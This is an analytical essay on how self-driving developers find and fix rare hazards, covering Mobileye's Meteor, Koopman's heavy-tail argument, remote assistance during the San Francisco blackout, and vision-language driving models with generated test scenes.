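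Meteor searches an index of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for things like visibility and rarity. The index also holds embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar clips, frames or objects close together. Users can search by words, by resemblance or by properties such as "night".

The process begins when the current driving model fails on its training data, where the software can compare the output with a label. In one example, the model has missed a person. Meteor examines the image and hypothesizes that the model detects people by their head, torso and legs, and misses them when clothing, the edge of the image or some other obstruction hides one of these parts. It then turns the hypothesis into search queries, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".

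Next, Meteor retrieves matching scenes, re-ranks them, picks the most informative and runs the driving model on them. If the model's error on these scenes is significantly higher than its average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and adds the scenes to the training data. If not, it treats the original failure as bad luck. When the archive holds too few examples, the company can generate more with a companion tool, Genario.

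This improves on a trigger because nobody at Mobileye had to suspect that hidden legs were a problem. It is also the best way to handle the yellow raincoat case, since the program itself looks for what the missed pedestrians have in common.

The test of the hypothesis is less convincing. People with hidden legs are harder for any system to detect, if only because less of them is visible, so we would expect above-average error even if the proposed cause were wrong. A better comparison would be with people who are fully visible but take up equally few pixels. If "most informative" means the scenes on which the model does badly, selecting them will also raise the error.

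Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) provides a second, even weaker example. Its hypothesis is that the model underrates obstacles that are small, low or visually ambiguous when they blend into the road, appear far away or do not resemble familiar objects. Nearly anything that is hard to see fits that description, so a test will almost certainly confirm the hypothesis but reveal little about why the model failed.

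### Training for the worst scenario

Once Meteor has a set of scenes, the driving model has to learn from them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the usual training objective is wrong for this purpose. Their example is a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. If the model gets this wrong every time, the failure is reproducible, meaning that it recurs across many variations of the scene, but it hardly affects the average error.

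A rare hazard has little effect on the average error. Suppose a rider on the ground appears in one training example in a million, with an error of 1, and the error in every other example is 0.01. The average error is then about 0.010001. Fixing the rider case completely would lower it by 0.000001. Cutting the error in ordinary driving by 1% would lower it by 0.0001, a hundred times as much, so training to minimise the average will mainly improve ordinary driving. The fleet's average distance between failures may also look fine, because so few cars ever meet a rider on the ground.

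One alternative is to minimise the largest error on any single example, in the spirit of an older technique called boosting. Then the rider would get attention, but so would every mistake in the labels. An image of an empty road with the label "pedestrian" would produce a large error for any sensible model, and training would concentrate on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore take the maximum over scenarios instead:

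$$\min_{w}\;\max_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a scenario described in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and $S$ is the set of such scenarios. $G(s)$ is a source of variations on the scenario, each with an input $x$ and a correct output $y$. As before, $w$ stands for the weights of the model $f_w$ and $\ell$ for its error. The expression in the brackets averages the error within one scenario, so one wrong label among 1,000 variations contributes only a thousandth of its error. The maximum is the largest of these averages. In the example above, the rider scenario has the largest average, so improving ordinary driving will not lower the maximum until the rider's error comes down.

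They call this scenario boosting and describe it as a game. In each round Meteor looks for the scenario on which the model does worst, and ordinary training then reduces the error on it. (They also have a theorem about why networks learn rare cases slowly from average loss.)

As written, the objective includes neither how often a scenario occurs nor how much harm a mistake would do, so an aeroplane on the road, another of Mobileye's examples, gets the same weight as a child. Training could also get stuck on error that no model can remove. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that there are many valid ways to drive through a situation, while a recording shows only one. In a scenario where drivers go left or right about equally often, some error will remain however good the model is. If that error is larger than in any other scenario, the objective will keep training focused on it. A developer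 could subtract the unavoidable error or weight scenarios by harm, but would first have to estimate that error or harm for every scenario, including the rare ones.

### Whether the tail is enumerable

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". This is trivially true in one sense, because every description in English is a finite string of characters, so one could list all descriptions in order of length, though the list would never end. But being able to write descriptions does not establish the more useful claim that Meteor will find the dangerous scenarios before the cars encounter them.

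Their definitions also make the claim easier to establish than it should be. They define a reproducible error as "simply a scenario the VLRM agent can name", where the VLRM agent is the model that does Meteor's reasoning, so every reproducible error has a name by definition. But a network could fail on thousands of images for a reason that is hard to describe, such as a certain texture at a certain distance, or a slight misalignment between two sensors. A language model might find nothing in common between those images, or might even miss the same things as the network. If the software that labelled the training data also missed the motorcyclist, no failure would be recorded in the first place.

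The search is another weak point. Meteor needs to find similar scenes to confirm that a failure is reproducible. If it finds none, the failure may have been a fluke, or the search may have missed similar scenes in the archive. Mobileye's index is richer than the setups that Embacher and colleagues tested, and probably works better. But if its search performed as poorly as theirs, many real patterns would look like flukes.

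Meteor deliberately excludes isolated accidents, but Mobileye's two accounts differ on what these are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use "black swans" for failures caused by spurious artefacts in the data, which a developer can safely ignore. Mobileye uses the same term on its blog for combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable and so impossible to train against. Leaving these real events out of the training data may well be reasonable, because a model can learn little from something that will never happen again. But passengers are still exposed to them, and if there are enough different ones, their combined risk could be considerable even though each happens only once.

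A developer should still fix the failures that have names, and there are probably many of them. The limits apply to the stronger claim that no one needs to think about hazards in advance once a fleet has the right tools.

### Results from outside Mobileye

Mobileye sells the systems that Meteor is meant to improve, and neither of its accounts of Meteor includes measurements of a driving model before and after Meteor was used. Other groups have tested parts of the idea.

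The most direct test comes from the University of Southern California and the self-driving truck company Stack AV. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks*, Das, Buxbaum and colleagues (2026) took a driving model that NVIDIA had built for cars and adapted it to heavy trucks. They trained one version on 229 scenarios from construction zones and accident scenes, and another on 14,891 scenarios of general truck driving, with the same number of training updates. They then compared each version's planned paths with those of expert drivers in 26 new construction and accident scenarios.

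| Training data | Scenarios | Average error over 6.4 seconds (metres) | Error at 6.4 seconds (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (car model unchanged) | 0 | 2.636 | 7.183 |
| General truck driving | 14,891 | 1.287 | 3.740 |
| Construction and accidents | 229 | 1.165 | 3.159 |

Training on 229 targeted scenarios worked slightly better than training on 65 times as many general ones. With equal numbers of scenarios, training on the targeted ones gave 19–26% less error. Training on the general scenarios first and the targeted ones afterwards gave an error of 1.254 metres, which is no improvement on the targeted ones alone.

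The result supports concentrated training, within limits. Most of the drop in error from 2.636 metres came from training on any truck data, and the choice of scenarios accounts for only the last 0.12 metres. The advantage also disappeared when each model could propose 16 paths and only the best one counted. General training then had the lower average error, at 0.663 metres against 0.697 for concentrated training. Das and colleagues had also named the two families of hazard in advance and tested on the same two, so the experiment tested fixing known failures but not finding them, which is Meteor's main novelty.

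The measure is also a weak guide to safety. Das and colleagues scored recorded scenes, in which the truck's plan has no effect on what happens next. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* compares two such scores with a simulation in which other vehicles react. Average distance from the recorded path identified the same best path as the simulation only 51% of the time, compared with 82% for the score based on human raters.

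Training on mined scenes had only a small effect on that better score. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Waymo collection and tested it on similar long-tail scenes. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 on a scale from 4 to 10, and adding more cameras raised it by another 0.08. They ran the experiment mainly to check the score and used a deliberately simple model, so a serious attempt might achieve more.

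Huang and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained the same model design on two different collections. On their long-tail test, the version trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark of mostly ordinary driving, scored 52.63 out of 100, and the version trained on their own long-tail clips scored 64.98. On the NAVSIM test, a model trained on the long-tail clips scored 72.73, against 81.95 for the one trained on NAVSIM, even though the long-tail model had extra annotations. Some of both gaps may come from differences in cameras and scoring. But if the second gap is even partly real, a developer who trains heavily on rare scenes has to include enough ordinary driving too, or the car will get worse at the ordinary driving it does nearly all the time.

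## The case that the list can never be completed

When a developer finds and fixes a failure, the car becomes safer only by that failure's share of the total danger. Koopman has argued for years that this share may be close to nothing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the summary of his 2018 position paper, warns that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety through drive/fail/fix, his term for driving the car until it fails, fixing the failure and driving on.

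Koopman argues that rare situations form a long tail that is practically unlimited. A learning system is liable to fail in situations on which it had too little training, so a developer who fixes failures one at a time will keep meeting new ones at nearly the old rate. In 2018 Koopman said that this could happen. By 2026 he thought that catching enough edge cases was easily a decade away, if anyone could do it at all.

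### A billion test miles in two worlds

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) supposed that a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles and that its developer tests it for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He wanted to check for a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, and thought the test should run up to ten times that distance. The benefit of the test depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

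| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between meetings with one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear during the test | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, nearly all once |
| Average miles between surprises after fixing those kinds | billions | 1.01 million |

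If there are 100 kinds of hazard, the developer sees them all and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000, the developer fixes just as many incidents but has dealt with only 1% of the kinds, so the car is hardly any safer than before. Surprises come at the same rate at the start in both cases, but the developer can tell the cases apart by how often the same kinds recur. Statisticians can use these repeats to estimate how much remains unseen.

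More generally, suppose there are $K$ kinds, a car meets each once in $m$ miles on average, and the developer fixes every kind that appears in $T$ miles of testing. The expected rate of surprises afterwards is

$$r(T)=\frac{K}{m}\,e^{-T/m}.$$

The fraction $K/m$ is the starting rate, and the exponential is the chance that a given kind of surprise has not appeared yet. In the second world, halving the rate takes about $0.69m$ miles, or 69 billion. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars were driving just over four million miles a week in February 2026. At that pace they would need more than 300 years. A fleet that drives 130 million miles a day, which is roughly what Elluswamy's figure for Tesla implies, would need about a year and a half if somebody noticed every surprise. So the height of Koopman's "ceiling" depends on how far the fleet drives compared with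 how rare each kind of surprise is.

Real hazards vary in how rare they are. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman suggests a 90/10 rule, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems and the other 90% cause the remaining 10%. For a car with one surprise per million miles, fixing the common ones would lower the rate to one per ten million. This picture is more plausible than either of the two worlds, and more favorable to drive/fail/fix, which achieves a tenfold improvement before it stalls. Whether it stalls too soon depends on how harmful the remaining surprises are. If one in ten of them killed somebody, the car would be about as deadly as the average driver, based on Koopman's rough figure of one death per 97 million miles.

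The same process works well enough for many other products. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online discussion, one participant points out that big technology companies write buggy software and fix the problems as they come up. Another replies that their software is still full of bugs, which is tolerable because it doesn't need to be highly reliable. Koopman makes a similar exception for driver assistance, where, unlike in a driverless car, there is a driver to fall back on. A system that rescues a driver from nine mistakes out of ten is a clear gain, as long as it does no harm the tenth time.

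### Ordinary things in unusual combinations

A list of strange objects would miss many of the cases that worry Koopman most, because those cases involve only ordinary objects. His main example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any adequate set of training data.

A self-driving car may see a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on it, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross if they seem to be planning to, and then go. If the pole is loose and a construction worker is holding it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two images may be nearly identical. Bright work clothing suggests a worker, as does a pole that touches the road surface instead of the verge. A construction zone would help too, but it may be out of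 sight round the corner.

Drivers near a school must stop when a crossing guard holds out a stop sign, but not when the sign hangs loosely at the guard's side. Koopman also wonders about a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. A vocabulary of 500 elements gives 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million sets of three, and each set can have several arrangements. No one could record them all, let alone label them.

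Recent incidents at Waymo fit the pattern. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that preceded the recall over police hand signals. A car had followed an officer's directions, then something temporarily obstructed the officer, and the collision followed. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a California Highway Patrol car while it was weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan's own first "traffic break" had confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

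Hogan expects engineers to solve such problems as they arise, "recall by recall". That would work if there were 100 kinds of surprise, but not if there were 100,000. The number of possible combinations doesn't settle which is the case, because most combinations need no special treatment. The single rule that a hand-held sign gives the instruction of the person holding it covers a vast number of scenes with different workers, roads and weather. Hogan's approach therefore depends on whether a network learns such rules from its examples or only learns the individual scenes.

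### New hazards and growing fleets

Koopman adds that even a list that was complete today would have gaps next year, because the world keeps changing, and a company that moves to a new city or country finds gaps at once. He describes a test car in Australia that got the distance to kangaroos wrong because its software estimated distance as if animals' feet were always on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have exposed the fault.

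This shows that nobody can finish the list, but the danger can still fall. Suppose that 500 new kinds of hazard appear every year, and that a fleet's developer fixes each one as soon as one car has met it. The fleet will eventually meet about 500 new kinds a year, since it can't keep finding more than appear. If it drives 200 million miles a year, that is one per 400,000 miles. A fleet ten times as large still meets about 500, or one per four million miles. The rate falls because every car benefits from one car's bad experience, which human drivers can't match.

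The calculation assumes that repairs are quick and that cars meet new hazards one at a time. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains why the second assumption fails. A blizzard or flood affects every vehicle in the area, and on Halloween, unfamiliar-looking pedestrians appear everywhere on the same evening. The paper compares this to a "zero day" attack in computer security, which exploits a flaw before anyone has a repair for it. A large fleet is then at a disadvantage because more of its cars fail before the repair is ready.

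Residents also experience the total number of incidents, whatever the rate per mile. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another batch of rare events into regular problems. He mentions a Waymo that could not handle a road closure caused by a grass fire near San Francisco. A police officer had to get in and move it, which the police could not do for a fleet of a million cars.

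### Weak points in the argument

Koopman's definition of an edge case traces nearly every mistake to too little training, so his premise that cars fail where they lack training cannot be false. The definition also fits badly with his own examples. In an essay on remote help, he describes a Waymo in San Francisco that drove into a junction because a person had wrongly told it that a red light was green.

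The 2019 definition is more useful. Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention and exposes a defect in the requirements, design or implementation. Even a difficult combination (their example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian) isn't an edge case if the car copes without special work. So there could be unlimited rare situations but a limited number of failures. A testable version of the claim would be that cars fail more often, per encounter, in situations that are scarce in the training data. This is very likely true, but how much more often they fail has to be measured.

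The broad definition also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Floods, closed lanes and school buses all become edge cases once cars mishandle them, yet anybody could have listed them beforehand. Koopman himself complains that grass fires in California are readily foreseeable, and that the safety standard UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. Incidents like these show that developers have prepared badly for hazards on existing lists. They reveal little about the hazards on no list. (Nor do they refute the heavy tail, since the commoner hazards would come up first in any case.)

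A sofa on the road and a mattress on the road could count as one kind or two. For Koopman's arithmetic, a kind has to be whatever a single fix repairs. If his 100,000 kinds fell into 2,000 groups of 50, and a fix for one member repaired the whole group, a billion test miles would reveal about 39% of the groups. Once those were fixed, the car would go 1.65 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. With groups of 1,000, there would be only 100 groups, and the second world would be the same as the first.

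Much of the disagreement is therefore about how widely a fix for one case applies to others. Czarnecki's argument from broad categories and Mobileye's from reproducible failures both depend on a fix applying widely. Koopman doubts that a fix reliably repairs even the original case. He and his co-authors also cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which a program that passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find and may still contain very slightly different ones.

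Whether the tail is heavy enough is an empirical question, and Koopman leaves it open. His 2018 slides label the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and his 2026 essay says only that the distribution might be too heavy. He suggests tracking how often new edge cases appear. If a car went a million miles without one, he would conclude that further searching was not worth the effort, but he would not treat the list as complete.

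Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, agrees with him on that last point. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. It also credits the company's cycle of collecting, retraining and testing with addressing the long tail systematically. The open question is what should protect people from the cases that the cycle hasn't reached.

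### Asking a person

Koopman argues that people must handle what training missed. Human drivers meet new situations too, and usually manage. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash and dragged the dog.

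Robotaxi companies already employ people to assist their cars remotely. At Waymo, the car sends a request, an assistant replies, and the driving software can use the advice or reject it. The assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. Koopman takes the use of remote assistants as an admission that training alone is not enough, and he sets four conditions for the arrangement to be safe.

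The car must detect that it needs help. This is the hardest condition to meet, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not learned. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in clothes of an unusual colour, it has no reason to ask for help. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) notes that cars from two companies have driven into fresh concrete. Recognising that a scene is odd may be easier than working out how to respond, but it still depends on a system whose training has gaps.

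The assistant must understand the situation, and a live picture may not be enough, since the car could have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. If someone is lying in the road, the assistant needs to know whether the car hit them or they tripped.

The assistant also needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that a person who joins in the middle of an emergency might need 45 seconds or a minute to catch up. At 30 mph, a car covers about three-eighths of a mile in 45 seconds. Connection delay is a tiny part of the total. Waymo, which emphasises its fast connection, gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. Remote help is realistic only once the car has made itself reasonably safe, so Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, wants the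 car to reduce the risk before calling for help. A Cruise robotaxi did neither after hitting a pedestrian. It moved off without waiting for help and dragged the woman underneath it.

Finally, the company must keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car can't reliably catch them. A car that asks about a traffic light because it can't tell the colour can't check the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, records that all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report questions this claim because a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an assistant's wrong answer.

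All seven companies also refused to tell the senator's office how often assistants step in. Without that number, outsiders can't know how much of a robotaxi's safety record comes from its training and how much from the assistants' help.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote assistance works on the assumption that only a few cars need help at any moment. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

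Waymo's training covered dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm the decision, and the requests piled up. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

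Such a backlog forms when many cars need help at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The true rates are secret, but suppose every car sends one request an hour and each takes a minute to answer. Then 50 assistants are busy on average, and 70 are enough. If 1,500 cars start sending a request every three minutes, Waymo needs 500 assistants for those cars alone. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam might have meant freeing particular cars first. An assistant who deals with each car separately may not see this.

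Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it means relying more on the car's own decisions. In Koopman's account of the same trade-off, the more often a car asks for help out of caution, the more staff the company needs in reserve. He wants companies to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one.

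### Checking every planned path

Another Waymo safeguard works without anybody noticing that a situation is new. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer of software on the car that verifies each path the main driving model proposes. According to the company's later account, this layer compares the path with hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, explained such caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best models still hallucinate and a car has no refresh button.

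The design resembles one that Koopman recommended in 2018, in which a "doer" built with machine learning proposes actions and a "checker" made of simple, conventional software vetoes unsafe ones. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so engineers can examine it to a high standard and need not trust the doer. Waymo's layer differs because it is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It can presumably judge more complicated situations than a simple checker, but it is harder to verify.

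For unlisted objects, the layer has an advantage over both catalogues and remote assistants. It checks every path, so the car doesn't first have to detect that an object is unfamiliar, and it doesn't need 45 seconds to assess the situation. It also doesn't need to identify the obstacle, because if the sensors detect something solid in the lane, a path through it is wrong whether it is a sofa or an aeroplane wheel.

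The layer's protection depends on the quality of the information it receives. In Waymo's 2025 account, the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If that model overlooks a pedestrian, the layer may miss the pedestrian too, unless it receives other sensor data separately.

Situations are harder still when the danger depends on what something means. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater and drove on into it, although the company had already described the layer by then. The stop sign in the worker's hand is difficult for a similar reason. A car may legally set off again after a full stop at a fixed sign, so the check helps only if the software has already worked out that someone is holding the pole.

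## The case for general knowledge and generated hazards

The web has many photographs of workers holding stop signs, with captions and articles that explain what the signs are for. A model trained on this material might handle such a scene even if no car in the fleet had recorded one. Another model might generate the scene, so that engineers could train a car on it without waiting for a real example. Either way, the car would depend less on its developer's catalogue.

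Writing for Motional, where he is a vice president, Kannan (2026) argues in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that there are far too many edge cases for anyone to devise a protocol for each. He concludes that the driving model has to reason through situations it has never encountered, as a human driver would.

### Joining a language model to a planner

Engineers have used several methods to get a driving path from a vision-language model, which normally produces text. The research model AutoVLA has special tokens for movements in its vocabulary, so it produces a manoeuvre token by token, as it does a sentence. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which uses separate components for language and action. A language decoder produces a chain of thought, a short account of the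 scene and of what the car should do. An action decoder then produces a sequence of actions, which the software converts into a path.

The vision-language part learns from images and text of all kinds before it trains on driving. Developers hope that some of what it learned will carry over to the path it helps plan for the car. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA presents the design as a way to make driving generalise to the long tail of rare situations. In the stop-sign example, the chain of thought might state that a worker is holding the sign and that the car should wait. This helps only if the action decoder then plans a stop.

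### Stated actions and planned paths

Wagner and colleagues used their German collection of long-tail scenes to test whether the actions described in a model's text match its planned path. In one example, a model's output described slowing down and steering slightly left because part of the lane was closed, but the planned path went straight on at the same speed. The researchers used a small classifier to extract four steering and acceleration actions from the text, then compared them with the planned path. All four matched in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model.

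This is a strict measure, since a single mismatch counts as disagreement. Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched 56% of the time. If the matches were independent, all four would match in about 10% of scenes, close to the 14% that Wagner and colleagues found.

They also scored the paths from 0 to 10, giving up to 10 for a path like the expert's, up to 4 for a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction, and 0 for a crash. They repeated the test on the four models built for driving, once with the reasoning removed and once with simple software carrying out the stated actions in place of the model's own path.

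| Model | All stated actions match the path | Score of planned path | Score with reasoning removed | Score of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

AutoVLA, OneVL and all six general-purpose and robotics models in the study stated better actions than they planned. The two Alpamayo models planned the best paths, which were better than the actions they stated. Removing the reasoning made hardly any difference to AutoVLA, OneVL or either Alpamayo model. Even replacing Alpamayo's text with nonsense made its paths only moderately worse. The action decoder probably relies directly on the camera images and largely bypasses the text.

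Wagner and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than ordinary end-to-end models do. The evidence is mixed. AutoVLA scored 3.13, below two ordinary models, UniAD (3.29) and DMAD (3.52). Alpamayo did much better than both, but its training data included a collection that Huang and colleagues put at 1,700 hours, whereas the public version of UniAD learned from nuScenes, which has 5.6 hours. A model trained on 300 times as much driving should do better whether or not it reasons.

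### Reasoning as training material

Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Motional's long-tail clips. They trained several copies of one model on the same clips and changed only the annotations. Some copies learned from the human driver's path alone. Others also learned from spatial annotations (where things are and how they move), decision annotations (what the driver did and why) or counterfactual annotations (which other actions would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe). Gemini wrote most of the annotations, and experts checked them.

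The score for each planned path is

$$\text{score}=c\,d\,(0.3\,p+0.2\,k+0.5\,h),$$

where $c$ measures the avoidance of at-fault collisions, $d$ staying on the drivable surface, $p$ progress, $k$ comfort and $h$ similarity to the human driver's path. Since $c$ and $d$ multiply everything else, a path that causes a crash scores nothing however smooth it is.

Adding all three kinds of annotation to the paths raised the model's score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100. The part of the score for avoiding collisions rose from 94.87 to 96.25, and the part for staying on the drivable surface rose from 92.10 to 96.25. These models planned without writing out their reasoning. A variant that wrote it out scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, against 70.91 and 0.2 seconds for a comparable one that didn't. At 30 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds.

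Training on the annotations helped, but having the model reason while driving did not. This is useful to developers because the improvement adds no delay on the road, but it differs from what Kannan describes. The test clips also come from the same cities and the same kinds of scenario as the training clips, so the gain doesn't show whether the model would do better in situations it has never encountered.

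Alpamayo 1.5 is a somewhat better test of that, because it had not trained on Motional's clips. Its score was only 50.45, mostly because its paths did not resemble those of Motional's drivers. But it scored 90.26 for avoiding collisions, about the same as UniAD and another planner that had trained on the clips (88.87 and 90.22), so some of what it learned elsewhere evidently carried over.

General-purpose models had more trouble with distances. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for the coordinates of objects in a scene, its answers were close enough only 2.4% of the time. A much smaller open model, fine-tuned on the clips, reached 46.3%. Broad training may well be enough to recognise a worker with a stop sign, but driving also requires an accurate estimate of how far away the worker is.

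### From a prompt to sensor data

The other use of general knowledge is to generate the missing examples. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates how a scene would look to the car's sensors as the car drives through it. Engineers started with Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. They then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and ordinary videos contain none.)

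An engineer can control the result in three ways. A written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and where other road users are. Driving inputs determine where the car goes, so an engineer can replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo notes that older methods, which reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D, break down visually when the new route strays too far from the recorded one. Waymo's model can generate the parts of the scene that the cameras didn't record.

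The company argues that simulators trained only on a fleet's own logs are limited to what the fleet has experienced, and that Genie's broader knowledge removes this limit. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have recorded. This would be useful for a catalogue like Czarnecki's, though the model has to invent whatever lies outside the video frame.

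Mobileye's generator, Genario, recreates scenes synthetically after Meteor has confirmed that the driving model fails on them, for example because low obstacles blend into the road. It works from the failure, its suspected cause and the conditions that trigger it. Genario then varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, changes the road, and adds glare, fog, rain, snow or darkness. One recording of a burst tyre in daylight could become hundreds of synthetic scenes of burst tyres at night in the rain. Mobileye intends these scenes to extend real data rather than replace it.

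Neither company has published measurements of how its generator affects a car's driving. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

### Somebody still has to think of the hazard

A generator that can show an elephant may not do so unless someone asks for one. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), annotators drew on their own driving experience to list about 80 types of unusual scenario. The researchers then dropped the types that their simulator could not easily show, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. They placed the remaining types, just over 50, in real street layouts to make more than 230 scenarios.

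These scenarios draw on some general knowledge, because language models control the pedestrians and some of the vehicles. The models follow instructions, such as to run across the road for a bus, and react to what happens around them. This adds variety within each type of scenario but no new types, so the collection lacks hazards that are outside the annotators' experience or that the simulator can't reproduce.

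A better generator would narrow the second set of gaps, since Waymo's can show snow, but it wouldn't narrow the first. Developers could have a language model write the prompts, but Czarnecki had such help and still found most of his hazardous conditions by looking at recordings. A generator is most useful for hazards that people can name but have rarely filmed, such as an earthquake seen from a car on a bridge.

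The scenarios were hard for existing planners, none of which had trained on them. On the types most likely to end in a collision, the best planner, a hybrid of rules and learning, scored 0.651 out of 1, and a purely rule-based one scored 0.644. For scenes where the car must interpret meaning, such as a police officer giving instructions, Gu and colleagues added a language model to a simple rule-based driver, and the overall score rose from 0.353 to 0.389. When the language model could also make the car stop, the car entered fewer forbidden areas but made so little progress that the score fell to 0.309.

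### Hazards inserted into real scenes

Researchers can also insert one hazard into a real scene, leave the rest unchanged, and compare what a planner does with and without it. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 850 scenes from nuScenes and 21 kinds of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian who steps out from behind something. A vision-language model judged 3,446 of the 17,850 possible combinations suitable. Image-editing software inserted the hazards, and an automatic review kept 3,181 pairs. People checked 168 of these and accepted 163.

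Each of the seven planners they tested drove into the hazard, or into the area it made unsafe, in more than 78% of the edited scenes. The edits shifted the planners' paths by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, but often too little or in the wrong direction. ST-P3, a planner from 2022 with no language model, had the lowest unsafe rate at 78.11%. Four planners built on language models had rates between 78.92% and 83.36%, so their wider knowledge gave them no visible advantage.

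Luo, Sun and colleagues also had a general-purpose vision-language model choose between five broad strategies, such as stopping or preparing to go round. It chose acceptably in 51.86% of scenes. When another model first checked the scene against the list of 21 hazards and passed on a short warning, this rose to 70.71%. A hazard list can therefore help a model that is supposed to manage without one. (The list covered exactly the hazards in the test, so the benefit for anything else is unknown.)

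*ExceptionDrive* gives the unsafe rate only for paths planned with the hazard in view, so it is hard to tell how much the reactions helped. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car at a point the real car later drove through, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They then checked two paths against the object, one planned from the edited images and one from the originals. Any difference between the two is the effect of seeing the object.

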